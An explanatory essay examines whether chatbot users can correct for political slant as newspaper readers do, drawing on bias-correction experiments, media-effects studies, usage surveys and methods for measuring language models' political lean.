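# Can users correct for political slant in AI systems the way they correct for news outlets?

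## What it takes to correct for a slanted source

Political slant is a systematic tilt towards one political side in what a source says, stresses or leaves out. Newspapers and broadcasters have always had it, and their audiences have long corrected for it by adjusting what they take from a source according to the direction and size of its slant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer political questions too. They run on large language models, programs that learn to write by training on vast amounts of text, and their answers can carry a slant that nobody chose. The companies that sell them mostly present them as neutral.

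Suppose a woman wants to know what share of a new tariff's cost falls on domestic buyers rather than foreign exporters. She finds a figure of 70% in a newspaper whose editorials have attacked tariffs for decades. She knows those editorials, so she lowers her estimate to the low sixties. Her neighbour asks a chatbot the same question and also gets 70%, in a neutral tone with a few links. He has no editorials to go by, so he cannot tell from the answer whether the figure is right, several points too high, or several points too low.

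### What counts as slant

An AI system can give wrong answers without being politically slanted. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, tested chatbots and Google's AI overviews on questions about voting. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who may vote, were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A wrong closing time for a polling station is an error, but it would be slant if such errors appeared mainly in answers that reach one party's voters. The lower accuracy in Spanish is systematic, but it is a difference between languages, and calling it political would require further evidence.

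A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, and two answers can differ in emphasis by chance alone. A Princeton group accounted for this when it audited ChatGPT just before the 2026 midterm elections (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). It had each participant send every question twice under each setting, used the gap between the two answers to measure chance variation, and counted only larger differences.

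Slant is a pattern across answers, so a user can't see it in a single answer. A source can report a true fact that helps one side without being slanted. If a tariff raised prices, for example, reporting the rise helps the tariff's opponents, but that doesn't make the source slanted. It would be slanted if it reported the rise under one party's government and ignored an equal rise under the other's.

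The tariff example has a numerical answer, but some political questions have no true figure to measure slant against. Whether a state *should* tax imports depends partly on values, so measuring slant there requires another baseline, such as the view a person would reach after hearing the best case for each side. People disagree about that baseline, so they will also disagree about whether a given answer is slanted.

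A user can also ask for slant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a self-described liberal Democrat named Taylor, who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude's answer favoured the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. Taylor had asked for the leftward tilt, so she could allow for it. The source of the preference for Bass over Raman is less clear. It may have come from the facts of the race, the voter guides Claude had found, or some tendency of the model, and each would call for a different adjustment.

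### What correction needs

To correct for a source, a reader needs:

- to know that there is a slant, since otherwise 70 is simply 70;
- to know its direction, because a reader who merely suspects the source has no reason to move the figure down and not up;
- to know its size on the question at hand, which can be ten points on trade and nothing on school closures, in the same newspaper;
- to want to adjust, which is least likely when the slanted answer is the welcome one.

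AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 21% said it was extremely or very important that information they consider factual includes information they agree with. Even readers who know about a slant and are willing to correct for it tend to correct too little.

A reader who doesn't know which way a source slants can still give everything it reports less weight, true or false. This blanket discounting looks like healthy scepticism, and distrust of chatbots is common. AP-NORC found AI chatbots the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government, with 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit and 71% only a little or not at all. Half of those adults never use a chatbot for this purpose, so the survey is weak evidence of how users treat an answer in front of them. Even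 if users were just as distrustful, they would not know whether the tariff figure was too high or too low, and they would discount a correct figure as heavily as a slanted one.

### What a news reader has to go on

A newspaper's clearest cue to its slant is its editorial page. If it endorses the same party's candidate at every election, readers have a strong hint about how to read its news coverage. Chatbots offer almost no such cue. In the Princeton audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. There are good reasons for a chatbot not to endorse candidates, but this deprives users of a clue, and an answer can favour a side without endorsing anyone.

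ChatGPT is as familiar a name as any newspaper, and some AI owners have well-known politics, such as Elon Musk, who owns Grok. But users can't infer a model's slant from its owner's politics the way readers can with a newspaper. A publisher hires the editors who choose the stories, and readers have had decades to learn how the owner's views show up in the coverage. A model's answers come from its training text and later tuning, and they can differ from what the owner wanted. Companies also replace their models every few months, so what users learn about one may not hold for the next.

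Rival outlets also help readers correct for slant. When two newspapers cover the same speech on the same morning, a reader who sees both can spot what either left out. Competing editors and media critics read the printed page too, and complain. Chatbots have competitors, but each answer goes to one person, and no rival reads it. The next user may get a different answer because the system draws on earlier conversations.

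A newspaper's audience is also a clue to its slant if most of its readers vote the same way. Chatbots have no such audience, so knowing who uses one tells people almost nothing about its slant. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Attitudes to them divide only weakly by party. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote.

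Without cues to its slant, a chatbot might even gain trust by seeming nonpartisan. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults are extremely or very likely to consider information factual if it comes from a nonpartisan source, compared with 12% if it comes from someone they agree with politically. But only 9% gave the same answer about information that an AI bot or agent had verified, so few people give AI that much trust for now.

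### The arithmetic of correction

A simple model shows what each missing piece of knowledge costs. Write the source's report as

s = truth + b + noise

where b is the slant on this question and the noise averages out to zero. Before reading, the reader has a best guess m, with variance T (the square of the standard deviation, or SD, which measures how far off the guess typically is). If truth, slant and noise vary independently and follow bell curves, the best estimate after reading is

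m + [T / (T + var(b) + var(noise))] × (s − mean(b) − m)

The reader subtracts the slant they expect from what the source reports, then moves their earlier guess part of the way toward the result. The fraction in square brackets sets how far they move. It is large when the reader is unsure of their earlier guess and small when the source's slant or noise is hard to predict.

In the tariff example, the reader's prior guess is 50% with an SD of 10, the report is 70%, and the noise has an SD of 5. The newspaper reader knows that her source's slant here is +6 points, so she subtracts 6 from 70 to get 64. Because she knows b exactly, the fraction is 100/(100 + 0 + 25), or 0.8. She moves 0.8 of the way from 50 to 64 and ends at 61.2. A reader who assumes that the source is neutral also uses 0.8 but subtracts nothing, and ends at 66.

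The third case is a chatbot user who is aware of slant but doesn't know its direction. For him b has mean 0 and, say, an SD of 10. He too subtracts nothing, but his fraction falls to 100/(100 + 100 + 25), or 0.44, and he ends at 58.9. This is blanket discounting in its most rational form. He lands near the informed reader's 61.2 by luck, because his caution pulled him back towards 50 and correcting for the slant required a move in the same direction. If the slant had been −6, the informed reader would have ended at 70.8, while he would still have ended at 58.9.

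| Reader | Estimate if slant is +6 | Estimate if slant is −6 | Typical error over many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the slant | 61.2 | 70.8 | 4.5 |
| Knows only that it could go either way | 58.9 | 58.9 | 7.5 |
| Assumes neutrality | 66 | 66 | 9.2 |
| Ignores the source | 50 | 50 | 10 |

In the last column, the slant varies from question to question with an SD of 10. The trusting reader is then hardly more accurate than someone who never reads the source, yet he believes his typical error is 4.5. The discounter is more accurate and knows how large his typical error is, but he stays close to his prior guess. If that guess was badly wrong, a correct report will move him less than it should.

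Published tests of a chatbot usually give partial knowledge of its slant in the form of a lean, meaning the slant's average direction and size over many questions. In the formula, a lean supplies mean(b) but not var(b). Suppose the lean is +6 and the slant on single questions varies around it with an SD of 8. The reader can now subtract 6, but with a fraction of only 0.53 he ends at 57.4, and his typical error is 6.9, a modest improvement on 7.5. A lean is much more useful when the slant is steady from one question to the next.

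The model is generous to readers. It gives them an exact prior, a numerical answer and no stake in the outcome.

### Why asking again does not help

Asking the chatbot the same question several times and averaging the answers reduces noise but leaves the slant, b, unchanged, because every answer contains it.

Say ten answers average 70. The variance of the noise falls from 25 for a single answer to 2.5 for the average, so a user who assumes neutrality moves his estimate nearly all the way to that average, to 69.5. If the slant is +6, a reader who knows this would estimate 63.7 from the same answers. The gap between them has grown from 4.8 points to 5.8, yet the trusting user now believes his typical error is only 1.6 points, down from 4.5. For a user who knows that the slant could go either way, the typical error falls only from 7.5 to 7.1, and a thousand more answers would not reduce it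 meaningfully further.

Averaging answers from different systems can reduce the error from slant that remains when a user asks one system repeatedly. With ten systems whose slants had an SD of 10 and were unrelated to one another, the typical error would fall to 3.3. But if the systems learned from much the same text and lean the same way, averaging will not remove the slant they share.

### Why omission is harder to correct than exaggeration

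So far the slant has been in an inflated figure, which the reader can lower or check elsewhere. When a source leaves information out instead, the reader has no figure to adjust.

There might be ten sound studies of a tariff, six finding that domestic buyers bear most of the cost and four finding that exporters bear a good part of it. An AI system's answer could accurately cite four of the first six and none of the others. A user who follows every link will find every claim confirmed, and may trust the answer more as a result. To correct for the slant, the user would have to know about the four studies that found exporters bear a good part of the cost, and a user who knew about them might not have needed to ask.

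Readers of a partisan newspaper can sometimes learn from what it leaves out. If a paper that has opposed tariffs for decades runs a long piece on their effects and omits employment in the protected industry, the employment figures probably weakened its case. That inference depends on knowing which side the paper is on and on the paper having had room for the figures. A chatbot's three-paragraph answer leaves out nearly everything written on the subject, mostly for brevity, so readers can infer very little from an omission.

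The Algorithms+Elections Project compared ChatGPT's answers with its memory of the user switched on and off. In preliminary results, the differences in slant appeared to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. If these results hold up, looking for loaded words or dubious links won't help users detect this slant.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

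The Algorithms+Elections Project puts the share of US adults who have used AI for election-related information at between 8% and 40%, depending on how the question is asked. It takes the higher figure from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and the lower one from Pew Research Center. Pew's October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults, reported by Van Green, gives the same 8%. Pew asked whether people were using chatbots for "information related to the 2026 elections" about three weeks before the vote, so someone who had asked ChatGPT about tariffs all year could truthfully answer no.

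Other pollsters asked broader questions. AP-NORC asked about information on the government. Verasight asked how people inform themselves about politics, both in its survey on voting help and in *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about news, as did its earlier survey, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. A Change Research poll, presented in caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), asked registered voters about their plans.

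| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Van Green, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | Getting information about the government from a chatbot | 11% daily, 22% at least weekly, 49% ever |
| caucusai, May 2026 | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% of registered voters |
| Verasight, March 2026 | Using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% ever |
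| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Using chatbots for getting news | 13% |
| Verasight, September 2025 | Using language models to inform themselves about politics | 24% at least weekly, 47% ever |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Getting news from chatbots | 9% often or sometimes, 25% ever |

Estimates of how many people get political information from chatbots depend as much on the frequency cut-off as on the topic. In the AP-NORC poll, 11% of adults use chatbots daily for information about the government, and 49% do so at least sometimes. The higher figure is about as large as the share of adults who use chatbots for anything. The weekly figures of 22% and 24% are probably the most useful for measuring regular exposure to political answers. AP-NORC also found that this use is growing. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who use chatbots daily for information about the government rose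 from 6% to 11%, and the share who never do fell from 69% to 51%.

Usage records do not depend on what people remember or count as politics. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined queries to Grok and a collection of donated ChatGPT conversations. According to Bode and Groome, 5 to 18% of the queries were political, and users asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for. These percentages are shares of queries, so they cannot be compared with shares of people.

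Among people who used chatbots for election information, 71% did so to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Fact-checking was also the most common political use in Verasight's March survey, at 24% of adults. These users rely on the chatbot to correct other sources, so they have nothing to check the chatbot against. They are still a minority. In the AP-NORC poll, 4% of adults said they first go to a chatbot to check news about the midterms, while 37% said they first go to an internet search. But a search may also return an AI-written answer. According to a Pew figure cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 65% of Americans see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

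## How well people correct for slanted news

The newspaper reader in the tariff example knew the exact size of her paper's slant and subtracted all of it. Few real readers could do that. It is also hard to measure how close they come, because researchers seldom know the true value behind a slanted story. The cleanest evidence comes from a nonpolitical task in which the experimenters set both the true value and the bias.

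### A bias of three dollars

In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran had 200 people manage an imaginary art gallery. In each round, the player picked one of two paintings, and an auction house sold a copy of it. Each painting had an average price between $17 and $29, and individual copies sold for about a dollar above or below that. An art agency then estimated the sale price. Some agencies' estimates were $3 too high on average, some were $3 too low, and some were right on average. Every agency's estimates also varied randomly by the same amount, with a standard deviation of $3. The researchers warned players that an agency might guess high or low because of the prices it usually dealt with, but didn't say which agencies did.

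Players dealt with two agencies at a time. For 24 rounds they saw the true price followed by an agency's estimate, so they could learn that agency's bias. For the next 48 rounds, with new paintings, they saw only the estimate, although their bonus still depended on the true price. Each player did this six times, with a new pair of agencies each time.

Perfect correction takes very little arithmetic here: subtract $3 from a flattering agency's estimate and add $3 to an unflattering one's. To find out what players actually did, the researchers fitted a learning model to their choices:

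debiased feedback = feedback − debias(source)

Q ← Q + α × (debiased feedback − Q)

Q is what the player currently thinks a painting is worth. After each round, Q moves a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the corrected estimate. The correction, debias(source), can differ between the three kinds of agency. If a player values a painting at $20, α is 0.5, and a flattering agency reports $26, Q rises to $21.50 with full correction and to $23 with none.

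Relative to neutral agencies, players subtracted $1.90 from flattering estimates and added $0.95 to unflattering ones. Both corrections went in the right direction but removed only 63% and 32% of the bias. Players corrected flattering estimates more, although one might expect people to be slower to correct good news than bad. A difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in five, so "about half the bias" is a fair summary of both corrections.

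Players' learning rates (α) were about the same for all three kinds of agency, so there was no sign that they learned less from agencies they thought were biased. Instead, they tried to correct for the bias but corrected too little.

Players were also fairly good at identifying the slant. They correctly judged whether an agency's estimates ran above, below or around the true price for 71% of the unflattering agencies, 69% of the flattering ones and 62% of the neutral ones, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Players who were better at telling the agencies apart also corrected more, though the correlation was modest (0.29).

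This knowledge faded once players no longer saw the true prices. Players who had worked with a flattering agency came to see its neutral partner as unflattering, and the reverse happened when the agency was unflattering. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that this happened because players undercorrected. A player who doesn't subtract enough from the flattering estimates overvalues the paintings, so the neutral agency's estimates look too low and the player concludes that the agency is unflattering. Similarly, someone who follows a left-leaning outlet and corrects for only half of its slant could come to see a neutral outlet as right-leaning.

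Players also chose the better painting less often while the true prices were visible than afterwards, apparently because they were busy studying the agencies' biases. In simulations, they would have earned slightly more by ignoring bias. A bias that adds $3 to every painting doesn't change which painting is best, so correcting for it hardly helps the player choose. Some players may have realised this and not bothered to correct for the bias, in which case the experiment understates how well people can correct when accuracy is rewarded. But the test was easy in other respects, because the bias was constant, the true prices were visible a third of the time, and nobody had a stake in the answer.

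### Newspaper endorsements

When a newspaper endorses a presidential candidate, readers already have a rough idea of the paper's politics. An endorsement of a Democrat carries little information about the candidate if the paper nearly always prefers Democrats, but a lot if the paper is conservative. If readers allow for a paper's politics, surprising endorsements should move more votes than predictable ones.

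Chiang and Knight (2009), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested how well people correct for slanted news, using the elections of 2000 and 2004. They took a survey of hundreds of voters a day during each campaign, which recorded the newspaper each person read most, and added the dates of the papers' endorsements. They then compared readers interviewed before their paper's endorsement with readers of the same paper interviewed after it. Of the 32,014 people in the sample, 12% were interviewed after the endorsement. The researchers estimated each paper's politics from its ownership and its readers' voting intentions before the endorsement.

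In their model, a newspaper receives some information about the candidates' quality and endorses the Democrat if that information is good enough to clear a threshold, p, which is higher for more conservative papers. A rational reader who sees a Democratic endorsement should raise their opinion of the Democrat in proportion to

φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and 1 − Φ(p) is the chance that the paper endorses the Democrat. The estimates gave the *New York Times* a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, so its endorsement has a weight of 0.20. The *Dallas Morning News* had a 17% chance. Had it endorsed Gore, the weight would have been 1.49, more than seven times as much.

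Chiang and Knight's model estimated that surprising endorsements won over more readers than predictable ones. The predictable endorsements of Gore by the *New York Times* and of George W. Bush by the *Dallas Morning News* each won over fewer than 1% of the paper's readers. The surprising endorsements of Gore by the *Denver Post* and of Bush by the *Chicago Sun-Times* each won over about 3%. Chiang and Knight also tested whether endorsements influenced readers apart from their credibility, as they would if readers took them at face value, and found no such effect.

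If readers correct fully for a paper's slant, the slant doesn't help its side on average. The *New York Times* would help Democrats slightly with nine endorsements out of ten, and the tenth, of a Republican, would hurt them as much as the other nine combined had helped.

The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The effect is statistically weaker when the model allows each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend over the campaign. It is no longer significant when a paper's leaning is measured by the politics of local residents instead of its actual readers, and there is no significant effect in the 2000 election alone. The task was also about the easiest kind of correction people face outside a laboratory. An endorsement picks one of two candidates, appears on a page that everyone knows is opinion, and comes from a paper whose political side readers have had years to learn.

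### Slanted coverage on television

News coverage gives the audience more to correct for. Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times, often for reasons that had little to do with local politics. By November 2000, it was available on cable in about a fifth of American towns. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan used this uneven spread as a natural experiment. They compared the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel, using a sample of 9,256 towns.

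Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News was available. Because many people in those towns never watched it, the researchers estimated its effect on viewers by dividing the gain in votes by the increase in audience from having the channel on cable. In their more cautious estimate, a gain of 0.42 points and an extra audience of 12.7 points imply that Fox News persuaded about 3.4% of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican. With other controls, the estimate rises to 8.3%. If only people who watched for at least half an hour in a given week count as viewers, it is between 11% and 28%.

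Fox News doesn't seem to have simply arrived in towns that were already turning Republican, because the towns that had it by 2000 had not moved towards the Republicans between 1992 and 1996, before the channel existed. If viewers were rational but didn't yet know the channel's politics, they would have taken some of its praise for Bush as evidence about Bush, and the effect should have faded as they learned. It was, if anything, larger by 2004, although growth in the audience may account for that. The remaining explanation is that viewers knew about the slant and didn't allow for enough of it.

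That explanation is incomplete. Part of the Republican gain came from higher turnout, and a channel can get its supporters to vote without misleading them. DellaVigna and Kaplan also couldn't separate the effect of slanted reporting from the effect of topic choice. A viewer might correct every claim about national security perfectly and still vote with national security in mind because the channel had talked about it all month.

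DellaVigna and Kaplan describe an experiment in which Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave randomly chosen households a subscription to either the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times* before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. The *Post* raised support for the Democrat, as one would expect if readers undercorrect for slant. But support for the Democrat also rose among people who received the *Times*, though not by a statistically significant amount. If they had taken the paper's slant at face value, they should have moved to the right.

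Competition seems to help. Fox News had a smaller effect on voting in towns with more cable channels, possibly because rival sources made its slant easier to see or diluted its influence. The voting data don't show which of the two happened.

### Facts that never reach the viewer

Television channels also slant their coverage by skipping stories. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", and to study it they paid Fox News viewers to watch news from the other political side.

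Broockman and Kalla ran the experiment in September 2020 and published it as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). The 763 participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week, according to Fortune (2022). The Columbia Journalism Review reported that 92% called themselves Republicans and that more than 300 participants, chosen at random, received $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. The researchers quizzed them regularly to check that they were paying attention.

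After four weeks, the Fox News viewers who had switched to CNN knew more about Donald Trump's positions than those who kept to their usual viewing, and believed less of what PolitiFact rated as misinformation about Joe Biden. They had also changed their minds on some issues and become more critical of Trump, though their views remained far from those of CNN's usual audience. If they had already been allowing for what Fox News left out, a month of CNN should have surprised them less.

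But CNN also has a slant, and its new viewers may have undercorrected for that too. Fox News viewers would move to the left whether they learned facts they had been missing or absorbed CNN's slant. Their gains in knowledge suggest that they learned facts, but their attitudes could have changed for either reason.

The economist Benjamin Enke removed that ambiguity by using numbers instead of news. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants had to estimate an average while seeing only a selected part of the evidence. A substantial share averaged the numbers in front of them as if nothing were missing. Many didn't even think of the unseen numbers, and the mistake became more common as the calculation grew more complex. A reader of the tariff answer would make the same mistake by treating the four cited studies as if they were all ten.

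Knowing why a source might be slanted isn't enough to make people correct for it fully. DellaVigna and Kaplan cite an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in which people who knew that an adviser had an incentive to mislead them still corrected too little for it. They also cite research showing that small investors follow stock analysts' recommendations despite the analysts' conflicts of interest.

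### Whether readers want unbiased news

A reader might be able to correct for slant and still prefer not to. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) reports experiments with more than 7,000 Biden and Trump voters on what people want from a news source.

The researchers used two pairs of real articles from the *Boston Herald*. The first pair covered an official report estimating that a proposed $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. One article gave both figures, and the other gave only the job losses. The researchers told every participant what the report had found, then told half of them about the balanced article and half about the one-sided article. A second experiment did the same for a Republican healthcare plan. This time, the one-sided article said that more than 20 million people would lose insurance but left out that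 the plan would cut the deficit by over $100 billion. Participants could then sign up for a newsletter with the *Herald*'s top stories on economic policy.

In the groups for which the paper's introduction gives a baseline, 18 to 19% of people signed up when the newspaper had reported both figures. The table shows how one-sided reporting changed that share.

| Voters | Reporting slanted to the right | Reporting slanted to the left |
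|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | down 8.6 points | down 2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump voters | up 0.5 points (not significant) | down 5.2 points |

Demand for the newsletter fell among both Biden and Trump voters when its reporting was slanted against their party, but slant in their party's favour had little or no effect. Voters did notice favourable slant, since both groups rated the newsletter as less accurate after one-sided reporting, even when it suited them. In a separate experiment, 54% of people who saw one-sided reporting mentioned political bias unprompted when asked to explain the reporting, compared with 12% of those who saw both figures reported.

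So people noticed slant toward their own side, rated the source lower for it, and still subscribed at nearly the same rate. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and the wish for confirmation mattered about equally to these readers. Motivation is therefore a real but limited problem, since slant toward their own side should have raised demand if readers had wanted only confirmation, and it didn't.

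People can sign up for a newsletter without believing it. A Biden voter, for example, might subscribe to a left-leaning source and read it carefully. The study also gave participants a summary of the original report to compare with the article, which news readers rarely have. Most people who read that a bill will eliminate 1.4 million jobs don't know that the same report included a figure about poverty.

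### Judging an outlet by its side

Without the original report, readers often rely on what they know of the outlet, and their own politics can distort that judgment. In a 1985 study by the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought it was biased against its own side. Psychologists call this pattern among committed partisans hostile media perception.

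Correction built on such perceptions can be worse than none. Suppose domestic buyers bear 60% of a tariff's cost. One newspaper slants the figure up to 66%, and a rival slants it down to 54%. A reader who sides with the first paper thinks it is neutral and that the rival understates the share by 12 points. She raises the rival's 54% to 66% and now has two sources that agree. A reader who sides with the rival can likewise lower the first paper's 66% to 54%. Both readers would have reached the correct 60% if they had averaged the two reported figures without correcting either.

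An outlet's name is a source cue, information about where a message comes from that people use to judge the message. In a 2007 study, Matthew Baum and Phil Gussin gave people identical transcripts of a news report on the 2004 presidential campaign, labelled as coming from either Fox News or CNN. Readers found the report more favourable to Bush when it carried the Fox News label. They were allowing for a slant that the text didn't have, or didn't have to the degree they supposed.

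The outlet's name matters less when people judge a plain fact. In *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019) showed 3,932 people a short article about Republican healthcare bills under a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. The article ended with either the correct statement that young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until 26 or the false claim that they would lose this cover at 18. Participants then rated the accuracy of the false claim.

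Reading the false claim made people much more likely to believe it shortly afterward, whatever their politics and whichever header they saw. The headers themselves made almost no difference. Democrats were slightly more doubtful of the false claim when it came from Fox News, by 0.2 on a four-point scale, but this effect didn't differ significantly from the effect on Republicans.

These results are mixed on whether readers correct for slant. Readers didn't reject a claim merely because the other side's channel had made it, so partisan discounting has limits. But they hardly used the source, and they accepted a falsehood about a provision that most Americans knew. Clayton and colleagues had picked a provision with support in both parties, so readers had little reason to suspect either channel of twisting it. Some readers may also have repeated what the article said rather than what they believed.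 The experiment can't show how readers treat a claim that helps one party, which is when the outlet's slant would matter.

Knowing who is speaking can also improve people's judgement. Clayton and colleagues describe Adam Berinsky's work on false rumours about Barack Obama's healthcare law. Corrections worked best when they came from a Republican, who might have been expected to oppose the law. As with the *Denver Post*'s endorsement of Gore, people gave extra weight to a statement when its source had no partisan reason to make it.

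### When trusting a like-minded source is sound

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argued in 2006 that people can trust outlets that share their views without being biased. In their theory, which Chopra and colleagues summarise, readers care only about accuracy but can't observe it directly, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe.

An example shows why this is reasonable. A reader is 80% sure that domestic buyers bear most of the cost of a tariff. She reads a report on the question from an unfamiliar outlet that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good outlet gets such questions right 90% of the time, and a poor one 50%. The outlet's report agrees with her. Given what she believes, a good outlet would report this 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a poor one 50%. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the outlet is good should rise from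 50% to 60%. If it had reported the opposite, her confidence should have fallen to 34%.

A second reader, who is 80% sure that exporters bear most of the cost, would lower his trust in the outlet to 34% after the same report. Neither reader has made a mistake, but each would now look to the other like a partisan who trusts only news that supports his side.

Both of them can reason soundly and still be poorly protected against slant. An outlet slanted towards a reader's existing view will agree with her more often than an honest one would, and by this reasoning she will take the agreement as a sign of accuracy. If her 80% came from reading that outlet, or others that draw on it, its agreement with her is not new evidence that it is accurate.

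The theory doesn't explain everything that Chopra and colleagues found. Their participants could see that the one-sided article had left out half of the report, and they rated the newsletter as less accurate because of it. Readers who cared only about accuracy would have lost interest whichever side the omission favoured. But readers usually can't see what an outlet has left out, and in that case the taste for confirmation and honest inference predict much the same behaviour. Surveys showing that people trust their own side's media therefore don't establish which of the two is the reason.

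### Labels and highlighted words

Ratings could help readers who don't know a source's slant, and several services provide them for news sites. AllSides places outlets on a scale from left to right, and NewsGuard displays a red or green shield according to how credible it considers a site.

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects* (2022), Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested NewsGuard's shields, which rate the credibility of news sites. They found that the shields did little to improve the average quality of the news people read and did not reduce their false beliefs. The shields also don't show which way an outlet leans, so readers can at most use them to discount everything it reports.

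Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, compared six kinds of label on 214 Americans. One highlighted the biased words in a text. A gauge showed the share of biased words, with zones for low, medium and high, and a bar showed the same share without zones. The other three showed the outlet's place on the left–right scale, the emotional tone of the text, and a trust score made up of small shields. A control group saw no label.

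Participants first read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, each with the label assigned to their group. They then read six statements about abortion without labels and clicked on the words they thought were biased. This tested whether they had learned anything from the labels that they could use without them. Three researchers had decided beforehand which words counted as biased, though they often disagreed at first.

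| Group | Share of biased words found | Share of clicked words that were biased |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 25% | 77% |
| Highlighted words | 37% | 82% |
| Gauge with zones | 38% | 76% |

Highlighting gave the clearest benefit. People who had seen it found more of the biased words and wrongly marked fewer neutral ones. Those who had seen the gauge also found more, but apparently mostly because they marked more words overall, since they were not clearly better at telling biased words from neutral ones. The plain bar didn't help people find biased words, and those who had seen it judged statements to be less biased than the control group did. Hinterreiter suggests that people took a bar filled to a third or a half to mean "not very" biased. Showing the outlet's position on the left–right scale had no significant effect, although this label comes closest to telling readers what to correct for.

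The group shown the trust score reported the lowest trust and the least willingness to share what they had read. Hinterreiter suggests that the score may have backfired by making people generally suspicious instead of getting them to read more closely. With about 30 people in each group, this is only a hint, and the study may also have missed modest effects of the other labels.

Whether readers agreed with a statement politically often affected how well they spotted bias more than any label did. Liberals and conservatives were both worse at picking out biased words in statements that matched their own views, so labels helped least with the bias readers were most likely to miss.

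Even the successful labels help readers with only one part of correction, noticing slant. A reader who spots "curdling economy" as a loaded phrase still has to decide what the economy is really like, and Hinterreiter didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Highlighting also can't show what an article leaves out. The *Boston Herald* article that gave only the job losses could have had no highlighted words.

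### How much readers correct

It is reasonable to assume that people remove about half of a bias they have had a fair chance to learn, though that figure comes from one experiment about paintings. In the tariff example, a newspaper reader who removed half of the 6-point slant would end at 63.6%, midway between full correction and none, so knowing the paper would still help her even if she used that knowledge badly.

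Readers can correct for more than half of a source's slant when the message is simple and everyone knows which side the source is on. Endorsements are one example, and the data on them are consistent with full correction. Readers do worse when the slant lies in what a source leaves out, and many don't correct at all unless they happen to see the missing material, as the participants in the *Boston Herald* experiments did. They also find slant harder to spot in the wording when it favours their own side, and aren't much inclined to leave the source even after they notice it.

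## How a language model's political lean is measured

Chatbot users don't get the cues that newspapers give, so they depend on researchers to measure a model's lean. Researchers ask the model many questions and score its answers. The direction and size of the lean they find depend on what they count as neutral, and they disagree about that.

### Political questionnaires

An early method, still common, is to give the model a political quiz designed for people. In the Political Compass test, respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion, and their answers place them on a chart with an economic axis and a social axis. The centre of the chart counts as neutral, but it may not match the political centre of any particular country.

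Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots in 2025 with this quiz and a 16-question Pew quiz that sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question in a new chat and told the chatbot to pick one of the listed answers. If it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They asked each chatbot every question three times and entered its most frequent answer.

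Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered came out on the left. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but Pew's quiz classified the same model as an "establishment liberal". A user would have got a different impression of Grok's lean from each quiz.

Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused. When Claude picked an option, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted. An answer obtained this way is poor evidence of what the model would tell someone who asks an ordinary question.

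Forced choices can also magnify a small preference. A model that would rate one party 51 and the other 49 will pick the first every time if it has to choose. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or politician named, and asked which was more logically plausible. The models linked US Democrats with positive descriptions 600 times and Republicans 48 times. But Brookings found that when Pew's quiz asked chatbots to rate each party from 0 to 100, nearly all gave both parties 50 or declined. The two studies used different models, so the question format may not account for all of the difference.

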